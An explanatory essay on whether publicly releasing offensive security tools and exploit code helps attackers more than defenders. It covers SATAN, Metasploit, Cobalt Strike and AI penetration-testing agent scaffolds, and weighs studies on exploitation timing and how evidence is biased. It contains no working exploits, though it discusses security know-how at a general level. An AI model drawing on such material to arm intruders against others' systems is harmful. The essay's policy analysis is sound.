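# What history shows about public offensive security tools reaching attackers

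## What offensive security tools are and why releasing them is disputed

Offensive security tools are programs that carry out or assist a break-in to a computer system, and their makers write or sell them for authorised testing. A company runs them against its own network, or hires somebody to do so, to find and fix weaknesses before an intruder finds them. Most of the tools surveyed in *Investigating the Ecosystem of Offensive Information Security Tools* (Duque Anton, Fraunholz and Schneider, 2020) were free, and all but two came with source code that users could change. Criminals and state hackers can download the same programs, and security researchers have argued since at least the 1990s about whether anyone should release them publicly.

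### The terms

Suppose a manufacturer has sold the same front-door lock to a hundred thousand blocks of flats, and a design fault lets anyone who knows how open it without a key. The fault is a *vulnerability*, which in software means a flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Public vulnerabilities get a CVE number, an entry in a shared catalogue, so that everyone who discusses a flaw means the same one. A *patch* is the manufacturer's repair, here a new cylinder for the lock. Each door stays vulnerable until its landlord fits the cylinder, which some take months to do and others never do. If burglars use the fault before the manufacturer knows of it or has a repair, it is a *zero-day*.

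An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A *proof of concept* is an exploit that somebody writes to show that the vulnerability is real. The term is used loosely. Some proofs of concept only crash a program, while others break in reliably and give an attacker everything needed for a break-in. Once attackers use an exploit against other people's systems, security people speak of exploitation "in the wild".

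In a *penetration test*, an organisation pays someone to break into its systems and report the results. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) distinguishes this from a vulnerability assessment, which is usually automated and only lists weaknesses, whereas a penetration tester finds a weakness and exploits it. A *red team* works for longer and imitates real attackers, because the organisation also wants to know whether its defenders notice. Defenders rely partly on *detection rules*, which are patterns that security software uses to recognise known tools or attacks.

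A *framework* is a maintained toolkit for exploiting many vulnerabilities or for controlling machines after a break-in. Metasploit, which is free, is the best-known framework for packaging exploits. Cobalt Strike is a commercial framework for controlling machines after a break-in. The intruder controls them from a computer called the *command-and-control server*.

The newest kind of tool is the *agent scaffold*, a program built around a language model so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. A language model alone can give advice but cannot act on it. The scaffold gives it tools to act with, memory to record the results, and a loop that lets it keep trying. In *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, Sabin (2026) describes current scaffolds in which a user supplies a target and an objective, and the agents plan, search for vulnerabilities, test possible ways in and change course when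 something fails. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls these programs "agentic offensive frameworks" in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026).

### How a tool reaches the public

The comparison with locks fails in an important way, because a program can be copied for free and used from anywhere against any exposed computer, while somebody has to cut each metal strip and carry it to a door. So a lot depends on how the first copy of a program gets out.

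Many authors release their tools as *open source*. They post the code on a site such as GitHub and let anyone use, change and share it. Anyone can also make a *fork*, an independent copy that survives if the author deletes the original.

Others sell a *commercial licence*, often only to customers they have vetted, which is called gated access. The maker of Cobalt Strike, for example, vets its buyers. The red-teaming firm Outflank (2021) built a private toolkit, partly because security software kept flagging public and even commercial tools, then began selling it to other red teams. Gated access can fail through *cracked copies*, which are pirated versions that run without the licence check.

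Publishing a single exploit is a smaller act. A researcher posts code for one vulnerability, perhaps alongside a conference talk, and can choose when to do so. Happe and colleagues describe an old dispute over this timing. Advocates of "full disclosure" publish at once to pressure the manufacturer into acting, while advocates of "responsible disclosure" tell the manufacturer privately and wait for the patch before publishing. Neither practice suits agent scaffolds, in their view, because a scaffold targets no particular vulnerability and its author has nobody to warn. The author also loses control of how capable the tool is, since users can later make it more dangerous by swapping in a stronger language model, without changing the scaffold's code.

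Finally, there is *leak or theft*, where the owner never meant to release anything. The usual example is the Shadow Brokers, a group that stole hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and posted them online.

### A short chronology

- 5 April 1995: Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema release SATAN, a free program that scans networks for known weaknesses (the date is from the University of Fribourg).
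- 2000s: HD Moore's Metasploit gathers exploits into one free framework.
- 2010s: Cobalt Strike gives red teams a commercial framework.
- 2013: The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact, adds intrusion software to its list; protests from researchers later force a narrower wording.
- 2019: Andrew Thompson, of the incident-response firm Mandiant, argues against unrestricted release and sets off a long quarrel on Twitter.
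- 2023: Researchers begin to try language models on hacking tasks.
- 2024–2025: Developers release a wave of AI penetration-testing agents.
- July 2026: A developer with the pseudonym Autumn-27 publishes the scaffold ARTEX for authorised testing, according to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026).
- October 2026: Autumn-27 takes ARTEX off GitHub, citing misuse, as Cox (2026), in *The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere*, reports.
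- November 2026: The security firm ThreatBook drops its open-source scaffold CyberStrikeAI after attackers abuse it, though forks remain, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

### The two arguments

People were already making most of these arguments the week SATAN came out. The Independent repeated an industry newspaper's verdict that Farmer was "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". The Daily Pennsylvanian's *SATAN program may wreak havoc on Internet* (1995) reported that a University of Pennsylvania official had warned the campus that administrators could fix the weaknesses SATAN found, and that hackers with the program could exploit them. The administrators planned to start scanning first thing in the morning because the release was due at two in the afternoon. A poster on the security mailing list Bugtraq saw no reason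 for the fuss, writing that "Crackers have their own tools anyways."

Silicon Graphics, Farmer's employer at the time, wanted to restrict access to SATAN. He recalled in Farrow (2014), *Interview with Dan Farmer*, that he left after the company gave him the choice of supplying the tool only to its customers, turning it into a product, keeping it unreleased, or leaving.

Twenty-five years on, Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, put the question as whether it is ethical to release tools that let attackers use vulnerabilities they could not otherwise have used. The case for release answers that there are few such attackers, and that defenders gain more in any event. It has three premises:

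1. Attackers have the capability anyway, because they own such a tool already or would soon write one.
2. Publication speeds patching and detection.
3. Restriction does not hold: tools that their owners try to keep private get out regardless.

If all three are true, withholding a tool mainly deprives honest testers of it. Amit Serper, a security researcher quoted in Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, argued that advanced groups that could not use a public framework would build something unknown, and that defenders would rather face a tool they can study. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a reply to Thompson, similarly argues that popular tools are easy to detect, so an attacker who saves effort by using one is more likely to get caught. It also questions whether access to tools can be restricted, citing the cracked copies of Cobalt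 Strike and the NSA's failure to keep its own tools from getting out.

People now make much the same argument about AI agents. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) defends the open release of an agent, arguing that it adds minimal risk because others have already released similar tools and anyone can easily build one. The paper adds that human testers are too expensive to employ continuously and that closed commercial agents are inaccessible to many organisations.

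The case against release also has three premises:

4. Release saves attackers cost and skill.
5. It arms them before defenders can react.
6. It cannot be undone.

Together they support keeping tools among vetted testers, or at least publishing later and with countermeasures attached. Bejtlich makes the point about cost most fully in *Security community tools help intruders*. He argues that while defenders have spent years trying to make intrusions more expensive, researchers have been doing development work that intruders would otherwise have to pay for. He also worries that publishing a technique immediately gives the lowest tier of criminals something only a handful of top groups had, and those groups were never going to attack everybody.

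Most of the disagreement between premises 1 and 4 is about which attackers one has in mind. An intelligence service that loses access to a public framework can write its own, but a three-person extortion gang may not be able to. *Adding to the Dialogue*, an essay in support of Thompson, grants that criminals would develop their own tools and calls this the best objection to his position, but replies that they have finite resources and would have to take the money and time from something else. Ideally, we would know the *counterfactual effect* of a release, the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, which is a large part of why the dispute has lasted.

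The two camps tend to picture different organisations when they discuss how quickly defenders can respond to a new tool. A bank with a security team can read about the tool in the morning and have a detection rule running by the evening. The essay counters that the vast majority of companies barely manage basic security, so they learn nothing they can use from a published tool. Miessler's position depends on whether organisations can learn from the tools. He leans towards more release where they can, and is willing to discuss controls where they cannot.

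The premise that restriction fails and the premise that release is permanent both rest on the ease of copying code. People who favour release infer that secrecy is hopeless, and people who oppose it infer that the author should think hard before releasing the first copy. Both can be right, because a private tool that eventually leaks may still have stayed out of most criminals' hands for three years, though the value of that delay depends on what defenders did with it.

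Some arguments fall outside the six premises. Supporters of release say that free tools let newcomers learn the trade, and the debating list *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019) makes this point especially about people without money or connections. In *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools*, the campaign group Privacy International values hacking as a check on companies that claim their products are secure. Against release, Bejtlich points out that when everyone uses the same public tool, investigators can no longer tell from the tool who broke in.

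### Who holds which view

Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, written when he was a researcher at the security firm Intezer, divides the camps roughly by occupation. People in defensive security tend to think that free publication arms attackers and gives up a chance to make their work harder. The other camp says that public tools educate defenders, keep penetration testers up to date and bring new people into an understaffed industry. Litvak thought that very little evidence supported either view. He had some sympathy for both, but told The Daily Swig (2020) that he doubted the benefit of command-and-control frameworks in particular, because they put everything an intruder needs into one download.

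The names fit his division fairly well. Thompson's employer responds to break-ins, and Bejtlich was once its chief security officer. Neither man wants to abolish offensive tools. Thompson accepts in his post that they serve security, but he objects to handing them out on the public internet. Bejtlich sees no point in asking researchers to keep their work private and asks them to publish countermeasures with it.

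AI may be changing people's positions. Patrick Fussell, who runs attack simulations at IBM, writes in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that sharing among professionals has usually been worth the harm. He is not sure this will remain true, now that every published technique can end up in a model that helps less skilled people carry it out, and he expects the most advanced work to move to invitation-only groups. Whether that would protect anyone depends on the same six premises, which the following sections test against particular past releases.

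## How to tell which side a release helped

The effect of a release depends on how many attacks happen only because the tool came out and how many fail only because defenders had it.

counterfactual effect = attacks added − attacks prevented

If the result is positive, the release helped attackers on balance. The number of break-ins in which criminals used a tool is neither of the numbers needed for this calculation, since some of those criminals would have broken in with something else.

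### A hypothetical calculation

Suppose that investigators find a free tool in 1,000 break-ins over a year, and that in 800 of them the intruders would have succeeded with a substitute, such as an older free tool or one they wrote themselves. Releasing the tool would have added 200 break-ins that year.

Suppose a tool turned up in 1,000 break-ins, 200 of which would not have happened without it. If defenders used the tool to stop 50 other attacks, its release caused a net increase of 150 successful attacks. If they stopped 200, the total did not change. If they stopped 300, the release reduced the total by 100, even though the tool turned up in 1,000 break-ins.

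Whether the tool could plausibly prevent 200 attacks depends on how many defenders use it. If 20,000 organisations test themselves with it, one in a hundred has to avoid a break-in because of it, but if only 2,000 do, one in ten has to, which is less plausible.

The answer is just as sensitive to the substitution rate. At 95% the release adds 50 attacks, and at 50% it adds 500. The rate also varies between attackers. Suppose capable groups carried out half of the thousand break-ins and could have found a substitute 96% of the time, while unskilled groups carried out the other half and could have found one 64% of the time. The overall rate is still 80%, but the unskilled groups account for 180 of the 200 added attacks, so the verdict depends heavily on which attackers one considers.

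The calculation counts all attacks equally, though shutting down a hospital is much worse than defacing a website. It also leaves out delay. A gang that has to write its own tool may attack in June instead of March, and some of its targets will have patched by then.

AI policy researchers use a related idea called marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the added risk of releasing AI openly compared with existing alternatives. Marginal risk covers only harm, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which sets out a framework for assessing it, acknowledges that the framework cannot weigh this risk against the benefits of release or account for the downsides of not releasing. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations do not systematically compare releases with existing tools.

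The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that many small marginal risks can add up to a large one. This applies to hacking tools because attackers' alternative to one public tool is often another. If ten researchers release ten similar frameworks, each can truthfully say that attackers had nine others to choose from, but the ten together may have given attackers something they lacked. A researcher deciding whether to release one more framework could reasonably reach a different answer from a profession deciding whether its members should release them at all.

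### Four biases in the record

Nobody can look up the substitution rate or the number of prevented attacks, so people estimate both from records of attacks that happened. Those records are skewed in at least four ways.

**Prevented break-ins leave no record.** A company that uses a free tool to find and close a security hole will never learn whether an attacker would have broken in through it. The problem affects security policy generally. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) argues that policymakers cannot say empirically how secure computer systems are, or which policies do most to reduce harm.

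Comparing companies that test themselves with companies that don't can easily make testing look harmful when it helps, because a company that has just suffered a break-in is a likely customer for a penetration test. Barnir and colleagues, who used survey data from Israeli firms, point out a similar problem with security spending, which often goes together with more attacks because firms tend to spend after a breach. They corrected for this by using survey questions about a cybersecurity directive to look for differences in precautions that did not come from a firm's own history of attacks. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, warn more generally that simple correlations give spurious results about security measures.

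**Well-known tools are easier to recognise.** Security firms write detection rules for popular frameworks, but an intruder's private program may not match any rule. If intruders use a public tool in 500 break-ins and private tools in another 500, and defenders identify 60% of the public-tool cases and 20% of the private-tool cases, the record will show 300 break-ins with the public tool and 100 with private ones. The public tool then appears to account for three quarters of the break-ins when it accounts for half. Private tools are also the most likely substitutes for public ones, so the same bias hides evidence of substitution.

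The size of this bias is hard to estimate. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) tested 12 sources of evidence about exploits and found that every one was skewed towards certain products or types of flaw. It also notes that when attackers keep an exploit secret, researchers wrongly record the vulnerability as having none. The paper covers exploits, not frameworks, so it supports the point about well-known tools only indirectly. *A different cup of TI?* compared two leading threat-intelligence vendors and found that, for the 22 groups of attackers both claimed to track, the technical traces they listed overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. This is another reason to doubt that anyone sees all of what attackers do.

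**Researchers more often write exploits for the flaws attackers would want anyway.** *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found public proofs of concept for 4.07% of low-severity vulnerabilities and 13.94% of critical ones. Attackers also have reason to prefer critical flaws, so if vulnerabilities with public exploit code are attacked more, some of the difference would exist even if nobody had published the code.

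Patches also make it harder to measure the effect of releasing an exploit. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks spiked when a vendor patched a flaw that the public had not known about, then gradually declined. The patch itself seems to alert attackers to the flaw. If a researcher publishes an exploit a few days after the patch, anyone who simply compares the number of attacks before and after the exploit's release will blame it for attacks that the patch would have caused by itself.

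**Most public threat reports come from firms that sell defence.** *A tale of two cybers* examined 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. It argues that the commercial reports are primarily marketing, and that firms prefer to write about novel methods and high-profile victims who resemble paying customers. Attacks on charities and activists get much less attention. Vendor-sponsored work also dominates research on whether threat intelligence is worth buying, according to *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025).

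It is less clear whether this bias makes release look better or worse. Firms that sell protection have some reason to emphasize frightening public tools. But a report about a break-in at a small business using a ten-year-old free framework would be dull, so published accounts may understate routine use even while automated detection overstates it. The other three biases mostly make release look worse than it was, which is a reason to give less weight to the evidence of harm, but not to assume that the unseen benefits were large.

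### Dates that turned out to mean something else

Much of the argument is about whether attacks began before or after somebody published the exploit, and whether the patch arrived in time. In principle, anyone can answer these questions from public databases. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tried to do so in November 2026 in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, and the most useful part of their paper may be its account of what went wrong.

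Researchers at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre collected public evidence of when attackers first exploited each vulnerability and when a patch first appeared, and linked each date to its source record. Their first run, on 28 October, produced exploitation dates for 5,620 vulnerabilities. They then found that 2,225 of these dates, or 40%, came from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code, and were the dates on which someone had published code. The collection program had recorded each entry as a sighting of an attack because the classification it followed had no category for a proof of concept.

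Reclassifying the entries reduced the number of vulnerabilities "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. Where evidence of a patch came after evidence of exploitation, the median lag fell from 39.5 days to 10.6.

This mistake is especially damaging to the dispute about release, because anyone who used the uncorrected data to measure how soon attacks follow an exploit's publication would have found that they came on the same day in those 2,225 cases. Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, had already warned about the same confusion in an earlier database, where many supposed zero-days were only proofs of concept that researchers had submitted to claim a bounty.

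Further corrections brought the figures down to 69 vulnerabilities and 7.6 days. One catalogue had used the vulnerability's publication time for 11% of its listing dates. The final figures are still imprecise, because 2,401 of the 3,756 exploitation dates are the day a catalogue listed the vulnerability, which may be years after the attacks began. CISA's catalogue, for example, listed 287 vulnerabilities on its first day. Only 875 dates record a first detection by a decoy machine or similar sensor. Patch dates often mark the day a distributor such as Red Hat shipped a fix that the original developers had released earlier. These errors can lengthen or shorten the gap, so Bonhomme and Dulaunoy treat it as neither a minimum nor a maximum for how long users were exposed.

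### What each kind of evidence can show

*Natural experiments* come closest to measuring a tool's counterfactual effect. In these, an outside event gives the tool to one group and not to another, ideally for reasons unrelated to how often either gets attacked. The group without the tool then shows roughly what would have happened to the other group if it hadn't received the tool.

The closest example comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access, for defensive work, to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits vulnerabilities. Rules that predated the model kept Chinese firms from getting it. Mosk compared how the two groups changed. Firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and the share of their disclosed flaws that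 attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

The lower share doesn't show that defenders gained, because the number of exploited flaws hardly changed. Of the flaws these firms disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. The share fell because the firms were disclosing many more flaws that nobody was attacking.

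Mosk also separates the supply of attack technology, measured by published exploit code, from its use in actual exploitation. For the firms given the tool, the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to other large firms outside China, with no significant change in the number exploited. This is modest evidence that more published code doesn't automatically mean more attacks. Because exploitation is so rare, the figures rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Anthropic also picked the firms deliberately, and Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". The release was private and went to defenders, so it can't show what happens when everybody gets the tool.

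*Matched comparisons* are the next best evidence. Researchers compare how often attackers exploited vulnerabilities with and without some feature, after trying to make the groups alike in other respects. Allodi and Massacci borrowed the method from the studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. In their raw data, excluding vulnerabilities in criminals' exploit kits, attackers had exploited 4.08% of those with a public proof of concept and 2.10% of those without one. They then drew samples with the same mix of potential damage as the vulnerabilities attackers had used. Among medium- and high-severity vulnerabilities in these samples, attackers had exploited about 12% of those with a proof of concept, compared with 5% of vulnerabilities in general.

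The gap remains after that adjustment, which suggests that it isn't only due to researchers picking damaging flaws. But the two groups might differ in other ways, such as how many people use the software. The attack data also came from a single vendor, Symantec, and showed whether an attack had occurred but not whether it came before or after the code.

Comparisons can also show timing if the data include it. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed publicly at once with those they disclosed first to vendors or other limited groups. They used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms, according to their post for the LSE Business Review. The two groups had about the same total number of attacks, but attacks on the publicly disclosed vulnerabilities started and ended sooner. Mitra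 and Ransbotham take the earlier end as a sign that defenders also moved faster. That is plausible, but the alerts record attacks, not patching. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute also compared groups of vulnerabilities in their study of published exploit code.

*Tool counts* are much weaker evidence about cause. Researchers can scan the internet for the command-and-control servers of known frameworks, and the totals show which tools are popular and where defenders should concentrate. But if a framework's total doubles, that could mean twice as many intruders or the same intruders switching from another tool, and some of the servers may belong to red teams. A full count of break-ins involving a tool would at least put an upper limit on the harm. In the hypothetical case, the release added at most 1,000 attacks if investigators caught every use.

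*Single incidents* come last because one case can't show how often something happens, only that it can. Suciu and colleagues cite a 2018 Windows vulnerability for which a published proof of concept set off real attacks within two days, which shows that publication can arm attackers before defenders can react. Occasionally an incident also provides direct evidence about substitution. If investigators recover logs in which an intruder's own program fails and a downloaded one then succeeds, they have good reason to count that break-in among those the release added.

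## Published exploit code, patching and attacks

Publishing exploit code could lead organisations to fix a flaw sooner, attackers to exploit it sooner, or both. The security company Kenna and the research firm Cyentia Institute looked for both effects in *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021). They found that attacks began sooner when exploit code was public, but found no sign that organisations fixed flaws sooner.

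The study covered vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. Kenna, which sells software for deciding what to patch first, had records of more than 6 billion vulnerabilities on 13 million machines at nearly 500 organisations, counting the same flaw once for each machine that had it. The data on attacks came from Fortinet, which makes security equipment, and other sources.

When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average. Organisations took a mean of 63 days to fix flaws with early code, compared with 53 days for the others, and detection rules for the flaws with early code also arrived later. Among exploited flaws, those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations.

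Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* quotes two of the people behind the study. Ed Bellis, Kenna's chief technology officer, said that the research "should remove any doubt", and Jay Jacobs of Cyentia said that publicly sharing exploit code "benefits attackers more than defenders". The research removes some doubt, but the same figures also support a much weaker conclusion.

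### The base rates

Kenna and Cyentia found that public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the vulnerabilities, that attackers had exploited 3.7%, and that 1.3% fell into both groups. For a thousand typical vulnerabilities, that works out as follows:

| | Exploited | No exploitation seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 13 | 52 | 65 |
| No public code | 24 | 911 | 935 |
| Total | 37 | 963 | 1,000 |

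Attackers exploited 13 of the 65 flaws with public exploit code (20%) and 24 of the 935 without it (2.6%). Flaws with public code were therefore nearly eight times as likely to be attacked, so companies should consider whether code is available when deciding what to patch.

But 24 of the 37 exploited flaws, about 65%, had no known public exploit code. Help Net Security points out that some of those attacks need no special code. In other cases, the attackers presumably wrote their own. Attackers also ignored four fifths of the flaws with published exploits.

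Attackers exploited 13 of the 65 flaws with published code in the table. At the same rate as the rest, they would have exploited about two. Even if publication caused the whole difference, withholding all that code would have prevented the exploitation of about 11 of the 37 exploited flaws.

The limit is much looser when counting attacks instead of flaws. If each exploited flaw without public code counts as one unit of attack activity and each one with code counts as 15, the 24 flaws without code account for 24 units and the 13 with code account for 195, about nine tenths of the total. This concentration on a few flaws with public code fits the claim that release saves attackers cost and skill, because people who attack in bulk seem to rely heavily on other people's work.

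### Why the gap may not be the code's doing

Researchers prefer to write exploits for flaws that attackers want anyway, which explains part of the difference. The order of events may explain more. Sometimes attackers exploit a flaw first, and a researcher then writes a proof of concept because the attacks have made the flaw important. That flaw still counts among the 13, even though the published code can't have caused the first attacks.

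The patch date also biases the comparison of early and late code, because it helps decide which group a flaw belongs to. Suppose two flaws become public on 1 January and attackers start exploiting both on 1 March. One vendor ships a patch on 1 February and the other on 1 June. Attacks on the first flaw started a month after its patch and attacks on the second started three months before its patch, although both began on the same day. Code is also more likely to precede the patch when the patch is slow. Any measure that counts from the patch date will therefore show earlier attacks on flaws with early code, even if the code had no effect.

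A small difference in the mix of products could also explain the ten extra days of repair. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their Google and Microsoft vulnerabilities, but roughly 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP business software. If every Microsoft flaw took 22 days to fix and every SAP flaw took 900, replacing just over 1% of a group's Microsoft flaws with SAP flaws would raise its mean repair time by ten days.

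Help Net Security reports that the researchers eliminated several competing hypotheses, but it describes only two, that publishing exploit code led to earlier detection and that it led to faster mitigation. Supporters of release expect these benefits, so the failure to find them counts against premise 2. Slow vendors and popular software could still explain the rest of the pattern.

I also read the averages cautiously because dates like these are usually very skewed. A few flaws that attackers exploited a year early could produce most of a 98-day average.

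Even a perfect comparison of flaws with and without public exploit code can't distinguish attacks that publication added from attacks that it moved from other flaws. Suppose a criminal who runs a botnet, a large group of hijacked machines, can choose from twelve public exploits. If one had never been published, he would probably have used the other eleven more. Fewer attacks would have targeted that flaw, and users of the affected software would have been safer, but the total number of attacks might have barely changed.

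### What the academic studies add

In Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison of disclosure methods, attacks came sooner after immediate public disclosure but were no more numerous. This agrees with Kenna and Cyentia about the head start but not about volume. However, Mitra and Ransbotham studied the disclosure of flaws, and a public description of a flaw gives an attacker much less than working code does.

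Allodi and Massacci did study code, and they too found that attackers more often exploited flaws with a public proof of concept. But their raw figures put the difference at about two times, and Kenna and Cyentia's put it at nearly eight. I would treat the direction as fairly well established and the size as unknown.​

In all of this evidence, the patch could have caused the attacks instead of the exploit code. The two often appear around the same time, and patches alone seemed to set off attacks in Arora, Nandkumar and Telang's data.

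*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploit code for only 3,164. For those, the median time to publication was two days, but a minority of exploits came out much later and raised the mean to 91 days. The type of flaw strongly affected whether anyone published an exploit, while severity raised the chance only slightly. This suggests that selection by severity is a weaker explanation for the Kenna and Cyentia figures than it first appears, although attackers may care about features that severity scores miss.

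Estimates of the share of flaws with public exploit code vary widely. Householder and colleagues put it at 4.1% within a year, Kenna and Cyentia at 6.5%, and *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* at 21.1%. The last figure is higher at least partly because the paper covers 13 sources, including public bug trackers, and counts written instructions as well as code. Some of the exploited flaws that Kenna and Cyentia counted as having no public code may have had instructions in one of those trackers.

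The same researchers tested whether public proofs of concept work. Eight participants tried to reproduce 150 vulnerabilities by hand and succeeded with 42 (28%) by following the published material. The reports typically left out about 30% of the necessary information. The participants reproduced 78.7% of the vulnerabilities when they combined several reports and used a language model to fill in gaps and diagnose errors.

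A proof of concept is thus often less ready to use in an attack than either side assumes. An unskilled attacker who downloads one at random will probably not get it to work. But many of the failures came from setting up the vulnerable software, which an attacker doesn't have to do because the victim already has. The jump to 78.7% also suggests that incomplete code protects people less now that language models can complete it.

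### A defender's case for publishing

Mayrhofer, who builds protections into systems and doesn't write exploits, defends publication in JKU's *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*. In the vast majority of cases, he wants researchers to publish a full, working proof of concept after telling the vendor and giving everybody a reasonable time to patch. He considers 90 days a workable compromise for most software.

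Mayrhofer has two main reasons. The first is that a full exploit is an excellent test case, because a developer can run it against a system to see whether the flaw is still open. Many developers who build defences, himself included, lack the skill to write such a test from a description. He admits that the test can only confirm the flaw, since an exploit may fail even when the flaw is still there. His second reason is that defenders who study many exploits find protections that make whole classes of later exploits harder, or notice that part of a system is so fragile that they should isolate it.

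Mayrhofer also mentions that an exploit can persuade people to fix a flaw quickly, but he considers this much less important. Kenna and Cyentia looked for this benefit and didn't find it. However, Mayrhofer would not expect it in the cases they examined, because their result on repair concerns code published before the patch, and he is defending code published afterwards.

The data raise two other problems for his argument. The figure of 15 times the attack activity applies to public code in general, so the benefits of publishing would have to outweigh whatever part of that activity the code caused. If only 28% of published proofs of concept work as written, most are poor test cases, though he could fairly reply that this is a reason to publish better ones.

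His argument from teaching is almost impossible to test with this kind of data. If an exploit published in 2018 led to a protection that stopped attacks on fifty other flaws in 2021, the benefit would appear as an absence of attacks in the records of those fifty flaws. A study that compares flaws with published exploit code to flaws without it would miss that benefit, and might even credit it to the flaws without code. Detection rules that defenders write from published exploits are easier to trace.

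### Before the patch, just after it, and long after

For *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write proofs of concept, including penetration testers, consultants and in-house security staff from five continents. The researchers found many of them through professional networks, so the interviews show the range of practices but not how common each one is.

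About a third of public exploit code comes out before a patch does, according to Help Net Security. Without a patch to install, an ordinary company can only watch for attacks or switch the program off, so any benefit must come mainly from pressure on the vendor. One interviewee said he reported a flaw to Microsoft, got no result, and put his code on the web. He said a patch arrived through Windows Update three days later. If his code hurried Microsoft, it helped users in a way that the 63-day figure could easily leave out. But a large company rarely writes, tests and ships a patch in three days, so Microsoft may already have been working on it.

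Al Alsadi and colleagues found that the vendor's responsiveness was the main influence on what authors decided to disclose. Another interviewee tried to report flaws in some smart lights, and the maker told him to go away. The pre-patch group therefore probably contains many flaws whose vendors were slow or hostile before anybody published anything. The finding also means that vendors can prevent some early publication by replying to people who report flaws.

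Householder and colleagues found that public exploit code appears a median of two days after the flaw becomes public. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) covers a Moody's report that puts the median time to patch at 87 days, even for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. A working exploit published on day two is therefore available to attackers while nearly all targets are still unpatched.

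Attackers now often start exploiting a flaw within days of its disclosure. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that the security firm Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026 and found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws and found that attackers went after 36% of them within a day of publication and another 27% within the week. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says the time from disclosure to exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025.

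*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports a much longer delay. Across 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the median gap between publication and confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and for 47% of the flaws it was more than a year. Much of the conflict between these findings comes from the dates used. Heaton counts to the day CISA listed the flaw, which can be long after attacks began, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found. Rapid7 reports on new exploitation in a single quarter, and CrowdSec's figures span less than two years, so both are likely to miss flaws that attackers take up after a long wait. Attackers probably exploit the most attractive new flaws within days and also use many old ones.

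Holding back exploit code for three months won't stop the fastest groups if they start attacking on day three anyway. It may still keep out slower groups, which wait for somebody else's exploit, until most people have patched. How long patching takes depends on the product. The following table uses the 22-day and 900-day figures from Kenna and Cyentia, and assumes that organisations patch at a constant pace.

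| Code appears after | Still unpatched if half are fixed in 22 days | Still unpatched if half are fixed in 900 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 94% | almost 100% |
| 90 days | 6% | 93% |
| 1 year | almost none | 75% |
| 2 years | almost none | 57% |

Patching in real organisations tends to slow down over time because the remaining unpatched machines belong to people who rarely patch, so the true figures for long waits are probably higher. The contrast between products should remain after correcting for this. A 90-day wait protects most users of software that updates itself quickly but hardly anyone whose software takes years to fix, so a single waiting period for every product makes little sense on these numbers.

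Some exploit authors wait much longer than 90 days. One told Al Alsadi and colleagues that he holds back a fully working exploit for "a year or two", until everything is fixed, and another gives users months to install the patch before he publishes. A third objected that a patch does not protect everyone immediately, as the table shows. Code held back for a year or two does little to make anyone patch sooner, but it can still serve as Mayrhofer's test case and as teaching material.

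Authors can also limit what they publish. Several of the 16 were reluctant to give anyone their complete code. One trusted only his national vulnerability authority with it. Another rarely gave his real code even to vendors, because he had heard of researchers who submitted theirs privately and saw it online a few days later. Others felt a proof of concept hardly counted unless it worked completely. One accepted only automated code that anyone could run with the same results, and another said the most enjoyable part was writing a "weaponized" exploit, meaning one ready for a real attack.

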